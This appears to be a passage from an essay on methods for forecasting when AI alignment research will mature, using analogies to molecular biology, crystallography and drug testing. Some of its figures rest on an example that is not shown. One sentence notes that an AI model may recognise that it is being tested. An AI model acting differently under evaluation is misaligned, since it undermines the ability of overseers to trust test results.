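Past fields also combined several parts. Molecular biology drew on phage genetics, biochemistry and X-ray crystallography, so its 35 to 40 years already include the wait for its slowest essential part. A forecaster who applies that figure to interpretability alone and similar figures to alignment's other parts, then estimates when the slowest will mature, counts the same kind of delay twice. If an older field had four parts like those in the example, it would have taken about 42 years. Using 42 years as the average for each of alignment's four parts, and requiring all four to mature, gives 87 years.

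To avoid this, forecasters need to divide the older field as finely as they divide alignment, but that can change the estimate unexpectedly. For example, X-ray crystallography is a better match for interpretability than molecular biology as a whole. Physicists invented it in 1912, and it first revealed the structure of a protein in 1958, 46 years later. Crystallography took longer to mature than molecular biology because it started 20 years or more earlier.

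The number of parts is also somewhat arbitrary. If the example had six parts instead of four, the average wait for all of them would rise from 42 to 49 years, and the average wait for the first would fall from 5 to about 3. A forecaster who relabels two subfields as separate parts, without giving the smaller parts shorter times, therefore changes the estimate with no new evidence about alignment.

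Splitting alignment into parts also multiplies the possible comparisons. With four past fields and two start dates for each, someone comparing alignment as a whole has 8 options. Someone choosing separately for six parts has 8⁶, or 262,144, before deciding how to combine them. For evaluation, a pessimist can cite the Orange Book, while an optimist can cite drug testing. The first well-known modern randomised drug trial appeared in 1948, and only 14 years later, in 1962, American law began requiring well-controlled studies of whether new drugs work. The pessimist can reply that an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested.

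Forecasters can limit this freedom by writing down the parts and the combination rule before they look up any dates. The rule deserves the most attention because it can change the answer in the four-part example from 5 years to 80. Forecasters also can't get the rule from the history of cryptography or any other field, since it depends on what people would need in order to trust a very capable AI system.
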